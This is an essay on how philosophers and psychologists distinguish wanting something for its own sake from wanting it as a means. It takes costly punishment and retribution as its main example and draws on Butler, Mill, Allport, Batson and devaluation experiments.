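# Criteria for telling terminal values from instrumental heuristics in human motivation

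## What is the difference between wanting something for itself and wanting it as a means?

A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake; philosophers also call the desire for it an ultimate desire. An instrumental value is something a person wants because they believe it leads to something else they want. Money is the usual example of an instrumental value, since hardly anyone would want banknotes that bought nothing. Freedom from pain is the usual example of a terminal one. Most cases are less clear. A person may want admiration for itself, for the jobs and friends it brings, or for both, and may not know which.

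The desire for retribution, that wrongdoers suffer because they did wrong, is one of the cases where it is unclear whether people want something for itself or as a means. Many people who feel this desire would give no further reason for it. But punishment also deters other wrongdoers, so a sceptic can reply that the desire is a wish for safety, or a rule of thumb that people follow because it kept their ancestors safe. Examining the punishment does not settle the question, because the same act can come from any of these sources.

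### One fine and six motives

In *Individual differences in motives for costly punishment*, Claessens, Atkinson and Raihani (2026) had 2,010 people in the United Kingdom and the United States play short games for small sums of money. In one game, the participant starts with £0.70 and another player with £0.50. The other player can steal £0.20 from the participant, which leaves the participant with £0.50 and the thief with £0.70. The participant can then spend £0.10 to destroy £0.30 of the thief's money, which leaves them both with £0.40.

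Claessens and colleagues describe nine strategies that a player might follow, and six of them lead a victim of theft to pay ten pence to make the thief lose thirty. The victim may want to deter the thief from stealing from them again, uphold a rule against stealing for everybody's sake, or hurt someone who hurt them. They may also dislike having less than the thief, prefer that everyone have the same, or want to gain ground on the other player whatever that player did. An onlooker who sees only the two losses cannot tell which of these motives the victim had.

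The list omits desert, and adding it makes the problem worse. A player who cares only that the thief did wrong and should suffer for it would pay to punish in this game and in the version where the thief robs a third person. She would not pay in the version where a computer decides whether the money moves, because there the other player has done nothing wrong. Claessens and colleagues predict the same pattern for a player who punishes to enforce a norm. That player wants people to behave better in future, while the first wants the thief to suffer, but they would make the same choices in all six versions of the game.

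Clavien and Klein (2010) surveyed experiments on costly helping and punishing in *Eager for Fairness or for Revenge?*, hoping to learn whether people ever act from unselfish motives. They concluded that the data fit both a desire for fairness and a desire for revenge.

### What punishment can be for

Deterrence is punishing to discourage later wrongs, by the same offender or by others who hear of the punishment. Incapacitation is punishing to make the offender unable to do further wrong, at least temporarily. A burglar in prison can't break into houses, even if prison frightens nobody. Someone who punishes for either reason treats punishment as a means. Retribution is punishing because the wrongdoer deserves it, apart from any good the punishment does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) describes deserved punishment as good "without reference to any other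 goods that might arise".

Retribution in this sense is narrower than a wish to hurt. Retributivists, the philosophers who defend it, also hold that nobody may punish the innocent, or punish the guilty out of proportion to the wrong. If a victim wanted the thief ruined over twenty pence, most people would call that vengeance. Experimenters tend to use "retribution" more loosely. In *The Value of Vengeance and the Demand for Deterrence*, Crockett, Özdemir and Fehr (2014) contrast a forward-looking wish to deter with a "backward-looking retributive desire to harm", which need not be proportionate. They also explain why it is hard to infer the motive behind ordinary punishment. The same fine satisfies the wish to harm by inflicting damage and serves deterrence by showing the offender that they broke a norm.

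Philosophers separate the aims of punishment by stipulating cases in which some of them are already met. In an example that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes from the legal philosopher Michael Moore's work, a judge must sentence a rapist who has since become too ill to offend again and has enough money to live on without crime. The judge could send him to a tropical island he has always wanted to visit, requiring only that he report to a prison now and then to be filmed in prison clothes. The videos would be posted online, and the public would believe he was serving hard time. Incapacitation is already complete, and the videos would provide deterrence as long as nobody discovered the ruse. Many people still feel there is some reason to punish him more harshly, and that reason can't be deterrence or incapacitation.

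The example is more useful as a definition than as evidence about what people want. Readers have to believe that the secret will never leak, and those who privately doubt it may still be thinking about deterrence.

### Chains of desires

The most common account of what makes a desire instrumental comes from a theory of practical reasoning that the philosopher Alvin Goldman stated in classic form in 1970. John Doris, Stephen Stich and colleagues set it out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*. In this theory, practical reasoning is a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce or sustain another desire. In the entry's example, a person wants an espresso and believes that the best one in town is at the bar on Main Street. Together, these cause a desire to go to Main Street, which can combine with a further belief to cause another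 desire, and so on until the chain reaches something the person can simply do.

A desire is instrumental if a person forms or keeps it by reasoning from another desire and a belief about how to satisfy that other desire. Otherwise, it is ultimate. A desire to see someone punished can be instrumental. Suppose a householder wants to keep his bicycle and believes that thieves avoid streets where the police have caught someone. He then comes to want the arrest of the man who took his neighbour's bicycle, and so to want to call the police.

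The account treats "for its own sake" as a claim about causes in a person's mind, which experimenters can test. If the belief that arrests keep thieves away sustains the householder's wish, the wish should fade once he drops that belief. The account also allows people to be wrong about themselves, since it doesn't require the householder to notice the chain. It doesn't settle how to classify a desire that a belief once produced but no longer sustains, as may happen when a person drops the belief and keeps the desire.

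Some desires must be ultimate. If every desire depended on a further desire, the chain behind any action would either go on forever or loop back on itself, and a person would have no starting point for wanting anything. But this argument doesn't show which desires are ultimate. A householder might want a bicycle for its own sake, or for the comfort and pleasure it brings. A person who wants a thief to suffer might want that for its own sake.

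Psychological egoists hold that people ultimately want only their own good. If they are right, nobody has ever wanted revenge for its own sake. The English churchman Joseph Butler used revenge as a counterexample in *Fifteen Sermons Preached at the Rolls Chapel* (1726). He observed that, out of revenge or friendship, a man "runs upon certain ruin, to do evil or good to another". Self-love does not explain why a man would ruin himself. The avenger acts from hatred, which is not concern for the other person's welfare either, so sorting all motives into self-interest and benevolence leaves revenge out.

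One reply open to an egoist is that the desire for revenge belongs to the avenger, so he pleases himself by acting on it. Butler anticipated this, noting that by such reasoning "no creature whatever can possibly act but merely from self-love", which would make the term "self-love" uninformative. Every desire belongs to someone, but that does not make the person its object.

The other, better reply is that the avenger may be after the pleasure of revenge. Butler answered that people get pleasure from eating food but not from swallowing stones because they have an appetite for food and none for stones. The pleasure depends on an existing desire. In the same way, the pleasure of seeing a thief pay up depends on having wanted the thief to pay.

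The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Psychological Egoism* reports concerns, going back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick, that Butler claimed too much. In the case of retribution, Butler's stone gives good reason to think that the wish to see the thief punished comes before the pleasure, but it does not show that the wish is ultimate. A shopkeeper who is pleased at the fine because he wanted it may have wanted it to protect his stock. In the *Notes to Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, Doris and colleagues call it "another, harder, question" whether anyone ever has an ultimate desire that someone else be harmed.

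### Three claims in one word

People who call retribution a terminal value can mean any of three things, and they often slide from one to another without noticing.

Someone who says they want wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake may be making a claim about psychology, endorsement, or goodness. The psychological claim is that the wish doesn't depend on another desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. The claim about endorsement is that they would stand by the wish after learning the relevant facts and thinking it through. The claim about goodness is that it really is good that wrongdoers suffer, whatever anybody wants.

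Wanting something for itself is different from endorsing the want. A man may hope that his former business partner fails, gain nothing from it, and be ashamed of hoping. He wants the failure for itself but disowns the wish. A woman who wants to go to the dentist fully endorses that wish but has it only as a means. An example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a madman who wants a chimpanzees' tea party to take place in the cathedral. He does not want it for the fun of watching, and he might arrange in his will for it to happen after his death. His desire is about as ultimate as a desire can be, and he might stand by it through any amount of reflection, but few people would conclude that the tea party is good.

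The payoff-removal test provides evidence about a person's psychology. An experimenter removes the benefit that a motive is supposed to serve, makes sure the person knows it is gone, and observes whether the motive persists. If the motive disappears, it probably depended on a belief about the benefit. If it persists, it did not depend on that belief, but habit or something else could still explain it. Neither result shows whether the person approves of the motive or whether anyone should, so those claims need separate evidence.

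Reflective endorsement is evidence of whether a person endorses a want, which is a separate question from whether they want the thing for itself. Someone who gives up on retribution after careful thought may still have wanted it as an end. The man who wishes failure on his old partner might reflect, decide that the wish is ugly, and rid himself of it, but it would still have been an underived wish while he had it. Reflection does give some evidence about whether a want was underived when it ends in a report like "I only ever wanted people to be safe", but people can misreport their own motives.

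To debunk an intuition is to argue that its origin removes the reason to trust it. Such arguments bear mainly on whether the thing wanted is good. For example, one might argue that the feeling that wrongdoers ought to suffer is only what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, after Nietzsche, calls *ressentiment*, a mixture that, according to Moore, includes fear, envy, cruelty and self-deception. If so, the feeling is poor evidence that the suffering is good, but the person may still sincerely want wrongdoers to suffer, with no further aim.

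According to the encyclopedia, retributivists must answer the charge by connecting the intuition with other deeply held moral principles. Only then can they treat it as sound "in reflective equilibrium", the state in which a person has adjusted judgments and principles until they fit one another. The claim about goodness therefore also relies partly on reflection. How much it does depends on whether careful reflection tends to find what is good or only what suits the person reflecting, and philosophers disagree about that.

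### Four ways of falling short of terminal

If the victim's wish to fine the thief is not terminal, it could be any of four things, and a test that detects one can miss the others.

The victim may want to fine the thief as a means, because he thinks a fined thief will steal less. This is the standard instrumental desire, and the easiest to detect. If he is convinced that the thief will never play again and never learn why the money went, he should keep his ten pence instead of spending it on a fine.

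The payment could also be a habit, an action that a situation triggers because it worked before, whatever its result is worth now. For example, the victim may have grown up with brothers who took his things until he hit back. Now, when someone takes his money, he hits back without thinking about the thief's future conduct or particularly wanting him to suffer. Telling him that the payment achieves nothing may not stop him, at least for a while, so a habit can pass the payoff-removal test and look like a terminal value. One difference is that someone who wanted the thief to suffer would look for another way if the first one were blocked, while a habit is tied to one response rather than to a result.

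An evolved urge is harder to classify because it can be both a proxy and a terminal value. A proxy, or heuristic, is a rule or urge that stands in for a goal because following it usually served that goal, whether or not the person has the goal in mind. Anger at cheats, for example, may have spread because angry people lost less to cheats, though the angry person thinks only of the cheat. If evolution left a real desire that the cheat suffer, then no practical reasoning in the person produced or sustains it, so by the account above it is ultimate, even though it is a proxy in an evolutionary explanation. The urge falls short of a terminal value in the person's own psychology only if evolution left a bare push to lash out, aimed at nothing.

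The last possibility is that the victim wants the fine as part of a larger end. Butler describes happiness in this way. He wrote that it "consists in the gratification of certain affections, appetites, passions", so getting what one loves is part of happiness, not a step that brings it about later. A punisher may likewise want the thief's loss as one part of everyone getting what they deserve, and want the honest player rewarded for the same reason. Removing the fine's later effects would not change her choice, because she does not want the fine for those effects. But she might choose differently if something else changed the whole. For example, if the thief had already suffered a loss that she thought was deserved, she might feel that he had already got what he deserved and keep her money.

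The practical-reasoning account handles this case badly. It counts a desire as instrumental when the person thinks that satisfying it will *lead to* something else. A part does not lead to its whole, so her desire for the thief's loss does not count as instrumental. Yet it would be odd to list that loss as a second terminal value, alongside people getting what they deserve. It is more sensible to say that her terminal value is that people get what they deserve, and that the thief's suffering matters to her only as part of that.

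### A function is not a motive

The evolved urge causes most of the confusion, partly because biologists and philosophers use "ultimate" differently. Biologists separate the proximate cause of a behaviour, the mechanism at work in the animal at the time, from its ultimate cause, the advantage that made the behaviour spread. Philosophers use "ultimate" for the desire at the end of a person's chain of reasons. So a biologist who writes that the ultimate cause of punishment is its usefulness is not describing anybody's ultimate desire. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* separates the two levels: punishment became common because it was adaptive, but people punish because of an intuition, which they sometimes call a sense of justice, and not because they calculate that punishment works in the long run.

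Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson argued in 1998 that the evolutionary effects of a behaviour do not by themselves establish the motive behind it, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows their discussion of altruism. In biology, an organism behaves altruistically if its behaviour lowers its own fitness, roughly its number of descendants, and raises another's. A creature with no mind can do that, so biological altruism cannot by itself establish an unselfish motive. Evolutionary benefit does not establish a selfish motive either. Natural selection might well give parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare. Such parents would want their children to do well for its own sake, and although this would help spread the parents' genes, it would be a mistake to say that they really want descendants.

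The economist Ernst Fehr uses the term "altruistic punishment" for cases in which one player pays to punish a cheat and a stranger benefits, because the cheat later behaves better towards the stranger. Elster (2005) accepts that the punishment is altruistic in its consequences but says that whether it is altruistic psychologically "is another matter". The punisher may not have been thinking about the stranger.

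Researchers disagree about the function of punishment. Raihani and Bshary (2019), in *Punishment*, suggest that people may have evolved to punish mainly to close the gap with those who have more, or to get ahead of them. Deterrence, in their view, could be an exaptation, a use that a trait acquires after it evolved for something else. People can know why they are angry at a thief without settling this question, so a motive is not the same thing as a function.

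Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz (2019) give more weight to a desire's origin. According to the encyclopedia, they hold that a desire for another person's welfare carries an egoistic "taint" if someone acquired it because it brought them rewards, and that it belongs in a different class from a desire that evolved through benefits to others. By the same reasoning, a wish for retribution that grew out of years of praise for standing up to bullies would have a selfish source. But they classify a desire's source separately from its purpose, and they allow that a desire with a selfish source can be ultimate. Someone who learned to hate bullies for the praise may now want a bully's punishment for its own sake.

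## Can something first wanted as a means come to be wanted for itself?

John Stuart Mill thought in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that things first wanted as a means often come to be wanted for themselves, and his main example was money. Coins have no more appeal in themselves than a pile of bright pebbles, so people first want them for what they buy. But many people come to care more about having money than about using it, and their desire for it can keep growing while their desires for the things it buys fade. Mill concluded that these people want money for itself, and he explained the change by money's association with the many satisfactions it has brought. He thought that power and fame become ends in much the same way, although these also give some pleasure directly.

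Mill thought this also happens with virtue. People originally wanted to be virtuous, he argued, only because virtue led to pleasure and, above all, protected them from pain. Through association they can come to love virtue for itself, even when it does no good in a particular case. Mill approved of this because people need to be able to rely on one another's conduct.

These observations were awkward for Mill, who also argued that happiness is the only thing people desire as an end. He answered that money, once a person loves it for itself, has become part of that person's happiness. The miser is happy to have it and unhappy to lack it. Mill treated virtue the same way, adding that someone who got no pleasure from being virtuous and no pain from falling short would not want virtue, or would want it only for its other benefits.

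In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore wrote that Mill's admissions stood in "naked and glaring contradiction" with Mill's argument that only pleasure is desirable because people desire nothing else. If happiness consists of pleasures, the pleasure of owning a banknote could be part of it, but the banknote itself hardly could, because it is not a feeling. If the miser wants that pleasure, money is still a means for him. If he wants the money itself, then people do desire something besides happiness, and he gets pleasure from the money because he already wanted it, as Butler argued about food and stones.

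But Mill's point about money doesn't depend on his theory of happiness. A desire that grows while all the desires it used to serve are fading is hard to explain as a means to satisfying them.

### Motives that outlive their origins

In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the American psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) argued that what Mill treated as an exception is normal in adult life. He opposed psychologists who traced every adult motive to a few instincts. One of them, William McDougall, derived a collector's enthusiasm for bric-a-brac from the parental instinct. Allport accepted that every motive starts somewhere, probably in the bodily tensions of infancy, but held that it becomes independent of its origin as the person matures. He compared an adult motive to a tree, which grew from a seed but no longer draws nourishment from it.

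In one of his examples, a sailor goes to sea to earn a living, later becomes a rich banker, and still longs for the sea. In another, a workman can't bring himself to do a slipshod job, even when his high standards cost him money. In a third, a mother who never wanted her child looks after him because she fears the neighbours and the law, and grows to love him. She still stands by him years later, when he is a criminal who drains her savings and the neighbours criticise her for indulging him.

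Allport also grouped very different experimental findings under the same name. Rats that had learned a task while hungry often kept performing it when they were full. Another experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, a liquid that dries to a film, and the rats were still making extra cleaning movements a month later, when a microscope showed no trace of irritation. A mollusc that burrows with the tide kept to the tidal rhythm for several days in a laboratory with no tide. In each case a behaviour outlasts its original cause, but this does not show that the mollusc has come to value burrowing, whereas the sailor longs for the sea.

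McDougall had already objected that if a means could turn into a drive, skills should become more compelling the more people practise them. Yet nobody feels driven to walk or get dressed just because they have mastered it. Allport conceded the point and narrowed his claim. He wrote that a learner driver is eager to drive, but once driving is automatic it only serves other purposes. Interests such as art, science and love last, he argued, because nobody ever completes them.

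Allport's reply usefully excludes automatic habits from motives, but it helps less with revenge, because a grudge can be settled. If incompleteness sustains an acquired motive, the wish to see a particular thief suffer should end once he has suffered enough. That would not make the wish instrumental, since people also stop wanting dinner once they have eaten it. But Allport's theory would then need another explanation for why the wish returns in full with the next thief.

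The more serious objection is that a supposedly independent motive may still bring a benefit that nobody has noticed. Allport's examples show only that the original benefit is gone. The banker may miss the company of a crew, or being young. The workman may be avoiding the shame of bad work, and the miser may be soothing a fear of poverty that his savings never removed. Allport himself wrote that smokers crave the ritual and the regular distraction as well as the drug, so a smoker who no longer needs the drug may still be smoking as a means to distraction.

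Schwartz and Wrzesniewski argue in *Reconceptualizing Intrinsic Motivation* that a consequence of an act need not be a motive for it. This matters because a sceptic can always propose one more payoff as the motive, and the pleasure of getting what one wants is nearly always a candidate. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski imagine a schoolteacher who enjoys her days, sees her pupils learn, has the respect of their parents, earns a good salary and gets the summer off. All of these result from her teaching, but the list alone doesn't show which she teaches for. They also criticise researchers who find that a reward improves performance and infer that people were working for rewards all along.

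Their example of a gardener suggests a way to find out. Someone devoted to gardening wants a beautiful garden but won't hire another person to make it, which shows that the result isn't all she wants. A similar test separates wanting revenge from wanting the relief it brings. Suppose a theft victim could take a pill that gave her exactly the relief she would feel at the thief's punishment, but the thief would go unpunished. If she would happily take it, she wanted relief, but if she would feel that it left the matter unsettled, she wanted the thief punished.

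Ends can also turn into means. Schwartz and Wrzesniewski describe two experiments. In one, nursery school children who liked drawing lost interest after adults gave them awards for it. In the other, students paid to solve puzzles became less interested in them once the payments stopped. Other psychologists dispute how reliable such findings are and how to interpret them. If the findings hold, people can lose a terminal value through reward as well as gain one.

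### How psychologists detect a habit

Mill saw that a person might also keep pursuing something without wanting it. He distinguished desire from will, the power that carries out a purpose, and held that desire first produces will, which later comes under the control of habit. So "we may will from habit what we no longer desire for itself". He thought that people could find out what they ultimately desire only by practised self-observation, with some help from observing others.

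Experimental psychologists later found a way to distinguish wanting from habit in animals that can't report their motives. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard procedure, the outcome-devaluation test. Experimenters first train a hungry rat to press a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, they make the pellets unattractive, either by letting the rat eat its fill of them or by giving it a drug that causes nausea after it eats them. They then return the rat to the lever and count its presses without delivering any pellets.

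Withholding the pellets is essential because the rat could otherwise learn at the lever that pressing now brings something nasty, and slow down for that reason. Without the pellets, it can slow down only by combining two things it already knows: that pressing brings pellets, and that it no longer wants them. Rats with moderate training do slow down, so they were pressing for the food. Rats with extensive training keep pressing, and psychologists call this a habit.

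In a companion test called contingency degradation, the food stays as attractive as ever, but experimenters break the link between pressing the lever and getting food by delivering pellets just as often when the rat doesn't press. A rat that presses to get food should slow down, because pressing now gains it nothing, while a rat that presses from habit should carry on for some time.

Both tests can be adapted to punishment. A devaluation test would require making the victim stop caring whether anybody steals from her again, which is hard to do. It is easier to break the link between the fine and the thief's later conduct, for example by keeping the fine secret from him. A habit of punishing could also persist after the link is broken, so it matters how easily people form such habits.

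The human evidence is weak. De Wit and colleagues found only one experiment in which longer training made people less sensitive to a reward losing its value. That experiment, published by Tricomi and colleagues in 2009, had 31 participants. They spent either one day or three learning to press keys for two snacks, then ate one of the snacks until they were tired of it. Those who had trained for three days kept pressing for the snack they no longer wanted.

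De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce the effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 Cambridge students learned to press a foot pedal when a square on a screen warned them of a shock to the left or right wrist. Some had two practice trials with each signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. Students with a strong habit should have kept pressing the pedal for the safe wrist, but those with more practice were no more inclined to do so. The other attempts were a version with loud noises instead of shocks, a different task with rewards, and two repetitions of the snack experiment. Each group had at least 24 people, although the effect reported in 2009 was so large that eight per group should have been enough to detect it.

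*Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* (2023) found partial evidence of habit. Participants learned to respond to some signals and hold back for others, and then the value of some outcomes changed. They made more mistakes when the change required them to reverse what they had learned, which is a sign of habit. Longer training made the responses feel more automatic, but it didn't make participants worse at adjusting.

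People may still have habits, since thirty-three trials with a foot pedal are a poor model of years of hitting back in childhood. But these findings mean we can't assume, by analogy with rats, that a person who has retaliated many times now does so from habit.

Failing a devaluation test may not indicate a strong habit. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, point out that people may also fail because their goal-directed control is weak. De Wit and colleagues favour that explanation for people with compulsive disorders, who do badly on these tests. Similarly, a theft victim who keeps paying to have thieves fined after the fines have stopped working may not have thought it through.

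### Stored values

Reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from rewards, explains more exactly how a habit could look like a terminal value. Researchers distinguish a state's reward, which is what the state is worth in itself, from its value, which also counts the reward expected to follow. In these terms, a terminal value corresponds to a source of reward. Something that is only a means can have a high value and no reward of its own.

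A model-based learner values an action by predicting what it will lead to and considering how much she wants that now. A model-free learner uses only a running estimate of how well the action has turned out in the past. Storing values in advance makes choosing more efficient but less flexible (Momennejad, Russek and colleagues, 2017, *The successor representation in human reinforcement learning*). The stored estimate doesn't record why the action was worth taking, so learning that the reason no longer holds doesn't change it. Someone who relied on such an estimate might feel a strong pull to punish without being able to say what it was for, and feel it just as strongly after learning that punishment would achieve nothing, as she would if punishment were a terminal value.

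Gillan and colleagues tested whether people who rely on stored values are more likely to form habits. Ninety participants paid one cent per turn to choose between two images. Each image usually led to its own box, which might hold a coin, but occasionally it led to the other image's box. If that box paid out, a model-based learner would tend to switch images next time, because the other image was the more reliable way back to it. A model-free learner, relying on stored values, would repeat the choice that had paid. Later the researchers announced that participants could keep no more coins of one colour, so playing for them only cost money. People who had shown more model-based learning were better at stopping, but the strength of their tendency to repeat rewarded choices did not predict who would stop. Researchers often use "model-free" and "habitual" interchangeably, as Miller, Ludvig and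 colleagues note, but in this study persistence went with less planning, not with stronger stored values.

Stored values do respond to experience, and this gives one way to tell them from terminal values. Suppose that in the stealing game each ten-pence fine has prevented one later theft of twenty pence. Fining has then gained her ten pence each time, and her stored value for it is 10. Now she meets thieves whom fines don't deter, so that each fine simply costs her ten pence. Suppose also that she updates by a common rule and moves her estimate a fifth of the way towards each new result:

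new value = old value + 0.2 × (result − old value)

Her estimate falls from 10 to 6, then to 2.8, then to about 0.2. After the fourth useless fine it is below zero, and she stops. Just telling her that fines were useless might have had no effect.

Now suppose that the thief's loss is itself rewarding to her, and worth 15 pence each time. While fines worked, each one was worth 25 pence to her in total. When they stop working, each is still worth 5 pence. Her stored value of fining falls towards 5 pence but never below it, so she keeps fining thieves however long the fines fail. A motive with its own reward can weaken when it stops being useful, but experience won't remove it.

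A second test is to block the person's usual response and see whether they look for another way to get the result, since only someone who wants it will do so. Allport's banker would pass this test if he took up sailing at weekends, which he had never done as a deckhand.

The two tests can disagree, because people may learn to value an outcome as well as an action. If thieves' losses have usually led to quieter times, a person may come to find the losses attractive and look for new ways of causing them. She would plan like someone with a terminal value, but her attraction would still depend on the quiet that the losses used to bring, and it should fade if they stopped bringing it. Mill's miser might be in this position. One way to check would be to see whether he kept hoarding banknotes for years after they could no longer buy anything. People also lose interest in things they once loved for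 themselves, so fading is evidence against a terminal value only if it follows the loss of the payoff.

### When the end is too distant to learn from

Experience can teach someone to pursue a means only if the benefit comes soon enough for them to connect the two. No animal could learn to eat by noticing that well-fed animals leave more descendants, because it would die before seeing the results. Animals that found food rewarding from the start left more descendants, who inherited that tendency.

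Deterrence has a milder version of this problem. The victim pays to fine the thief immediately, but the fine saves her money only in a later round, and only if the thief has learned not to steal, which may take several fines. If she judges each fine by its immediate result, she will see only losses and may give up before he learns.

MacGlashan, Littman and Cushman (2014), in *Flexible theft and resolute punishment*, simulated the evolution of agents that could steal from each other and punish theft. The agents learned by Q-learning, a model-free method that stores a value for each action in each situation. An agent's objective rewards determined how many offspring it had, while its subjective rewards, which evolved by natural selection, determined what it learned. An agent could therefore be born finding punishment rewarding even though punishing reduced its objective rewards at the time.

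The agents typically evolved a bias towards punishing thieves that was too strong for them to unlearn. They also evolved a bias against stealing, but it was weak enough to unlearn quickly, which let them exploit victims who didn't punish. People showed roughly the same pattern in a similar experiment, adjusting readily as thieves but remaining stubborn as punishers.

*Evolution of flexibility and rigidity in retaliatory punishment* (Morris, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) later used evolutionary analysis, further simulations and an experiment to study what makes one role flexible and the other rigid. Flexibility helps both players because opponents differ. A thief who can learn will leave punishers alone and rob everybody else, and a victim who can learn will not waste money punishing thieves who never reform. But flexibility is also risky, because an opponent who holds out can train a flexible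 player to give in.

When two learners meet, the outcome depends on who gives in first. With the sums used above, a thief who is fined every time loses ten pence per theft, so he should eventually stop. But the victim also loses ten pence each time she fines him, and if she stops first, he can rob her indefinitely. A victim who finds punishment rewarding in itself will not stop, and a thief who can learn will then leave her alone. According to Morris and colleagues' analysis, rigidity evolves in whichever role would otherwise back down first. If thieves gave in sooner, selection could instead produce stubborn thieves and victims who learn to put up with them.

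Game theorists have a more general method for such questions, called the indirect evolutionary approach. Players in a game choose according to their own preferences, the payoffs determine how many descendants they have, and the preferences evolve. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* applies this method to altruism and to spite, which means valuing a reduction in someone else's fitness for its own sake.

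The simulations show that a taste for retaliation could have evolved through deterrence, but not that it did. Some researchers think payback motives have an older and simpler origin. The simulations also can't show whether the taste is for making thieves suffer or simply for hitting back, because Q-learning agents don't plan and would behave identically in the simulation with either taste.

### Does the history matter?

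A desire that began as a means can now be terminal. Taken literally, the practical-reasoning account would make any such desire instrumental forever, because it counts what once produced a desire as well as what sustains it now. That would misdescribe the mother in Allport's example, who began caring for her child out of fear and would now be baffled by the suggestion that she does it for the neighbours. It is better to follow Allport's principle that "whatever drives, drives now" and classify a desire by what currently sustains it.

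Even on this view, a desire that persists isn't necessarily terminal. It may still be instrumental if continuing relief or approval keeps it going, even if the person has long forgotten how it started. Mill added that habit gives no reason to presume that something is good in itself.

A desire can also become partly independent of the purpose it first served. A shopkeeper who first wanted shoplifters punished to protect his stock may now want it both for that reason and for its own sake. If he sold the shop, he might still want them punished, but less.

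## What does it show if a motive persists after its payoff is removed?

Selling the shop is a rough payoff-removal test of the shopkeeper's wish to see shoplifters punished. Once he has no stock, protecting it can't explain whatever remains of that wish.

The social psychologist Daniel Batson spent decades using this kind of reasoning to ask whether people ever help others without ultimately aiming to benefit themselves. Batson and Shaw (1991), in *Evidence for Altruism*, compare a single act that could serve two ultimate goals to "one equation with two unknowns". In their example, Suzie, who loves music, is unusually attentive one morning to her colleague Frank, who has money. Frank can't tell whether she likes him or wants him to take her to a concert that weekend. At lunch, Suzie finds that her father has sent her two tickets to the concert. If she then walks coolly past Frank to invite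 John, Frank knows she was attentive because she wanted to go to the concert.

The comparison with algebra is almost literal:

Suzie's attention = pull of the concert + pull of everything else

In the morning, Frank sees only how much attention Suzie pays him, not how much of it is due to the concert. The tickets remove the concert as a motive, so any attention that remains after lunch must have another source. In the story, none remains. If Suzie had stayed attentive, Frank could have concluded that the concert wasn't her only motive, but not that she liked him, since she might have wanted a lift home or help with a report.

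According to *Altruism*, an In-Mind article by psychologists who ran experiments of this kind, a goal is not ultimate if people continue a behaviour after it stops being the best route to that goal. Researchers can then "cross it off the list". For example, a student who stays interested in a subject after the grades are in was not just after a grade. The psychologists add that simply asking people about their motives won't work, because they often don't know them or won't admit to them.

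The rule is slightly too strong. Batson and Shaw accept that a person can have several ultimate goals at once, so the student may have wanted both the grade and the knowledge for their own sake. Her continued interest shows only that something besides the grade sustained it. Researchers also have to think of a goal before they can remove it, which is why Batson and Shaw begin by listing the possible goals. A payoff nobody thought of stays in the "everything else" term.

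In the stealing game, an experimenter can remove the payoff by keeping the fine secret from the thief. The experimenter can also do what Suzie's father did and provide the benefit for free, in this case by announcing that the thief has left the game. If the fine is secret, the victim still faces more thefts and may pay for it in the faint hope that it helps. If the thief has left, a fine can no longer help her, so fining him anyway is better evidence that deterrence isn't her motive.

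### What else can keep a motive going

If the victim keeps paying, one possible explanation is that she doesn't believe the payoff is gone. She may have heard that the thief will never learn about the fine but still suspect that he will. Even a small doubt can make the fine worthwhile. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that the secret will leak, and that a leak would prevent ten later thefts of twenty pence, the fine saves her twenty pence on average and costs her ten.

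Experimenters can reduce this doubt by letting participants see how the secrecy works, and can measure what remains by asking them afterwards what they believed. They can also vary the chance of a leak, since a higher chance should make victims pay more readily if they want to deter the thief, but not if they don't care about deterrence. The experiment also needs some participants who are known to care about the payoff. If even they don't change their behaviour when it is removed, the experimenter may have failed to convince anybody.

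A secret fine can't deter theft, but the victim may also be getting something else from it. It closes the gap between her and the thief, brings her relief, and perhaps pleases an experimenter who seems to expect it. Experimenters can control for these payoffs by removing them too, or by providing them another way. For example, if she pays to avoid having less than the thief, she should stop when the experimenter makes up the difference from another source.

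Habit can also keep her paying, just as an overtrained rat keeps pressing its lever. Experimenters could help rule this out by blocking her usual way of punishing or by letting her experience many useless fines first. They could also study people who have had little time to form habits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes research by Felix Warneken and colleagues in which children of about 18 months crossed a room, unprompted, to pick up a clothespin that an adult had dropped. They helped even when it meant leaving a new toy, and even when no parent was there. But adults may already have rewarded them for helping, so their behavior could also be a learned response.

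Finally, the victim may be following a general rule in a case where it brings no benefit. A driver who stops at a red light on an empty road doesn't value stopping for itself, and she may know that stopping now protects nobody. She stops because always stopping is safer than judging each junction for herself. A victim may punish every thief for a similar reason, and unlike someone acting from habit, she could explain what she is doing.

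To check for this, experimenters can ask her to choose a rule that applies only to games with secret fines. The general benefits of punishing thieves don't favour a rule of punishing in those games, so they don't explain her choice if she still chooses to punish. She might, however, want to keep the rule for its own sake. She would then have a terminal value, but she would value obedience to the rule, and the thief's suffering would matter only because the rule requires it.

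### When the motive fades

If the victim stops paying to fine the thief once the fines are secret, deterrence was probably part of her reason for paying. But she may also have a terminal motive that is too weak to make her pay without deterrence. She may want the thief to suffer for its own sake, but less than she wants to keep her ten pence. In that case, she would still pay for a secret fine if it cost her less.

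Removing the payoff can also remove what she wanted for its own sake. If the experimenter makes deterrence unnecessary by telling her that the thief has reformed, she may decide that he no longer deserves to suffer. If she stops fining him for that reason, that isn't evidence that she was trying to deter him. It would be better to tell her that he has moved to a game where he can't steal, because that implies nothing about his character.

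Often a motive only weakens when its payoff is removed. Batson and Shaw assume that compatible motives add together, so a victim with two reasons to punish should punish less when she loses one of them. Researchers who record only whether people punished will miss this, so they need to record how much each person was willing to pay to punish before and after the payoff was removed.

### A worked example with invented numbers

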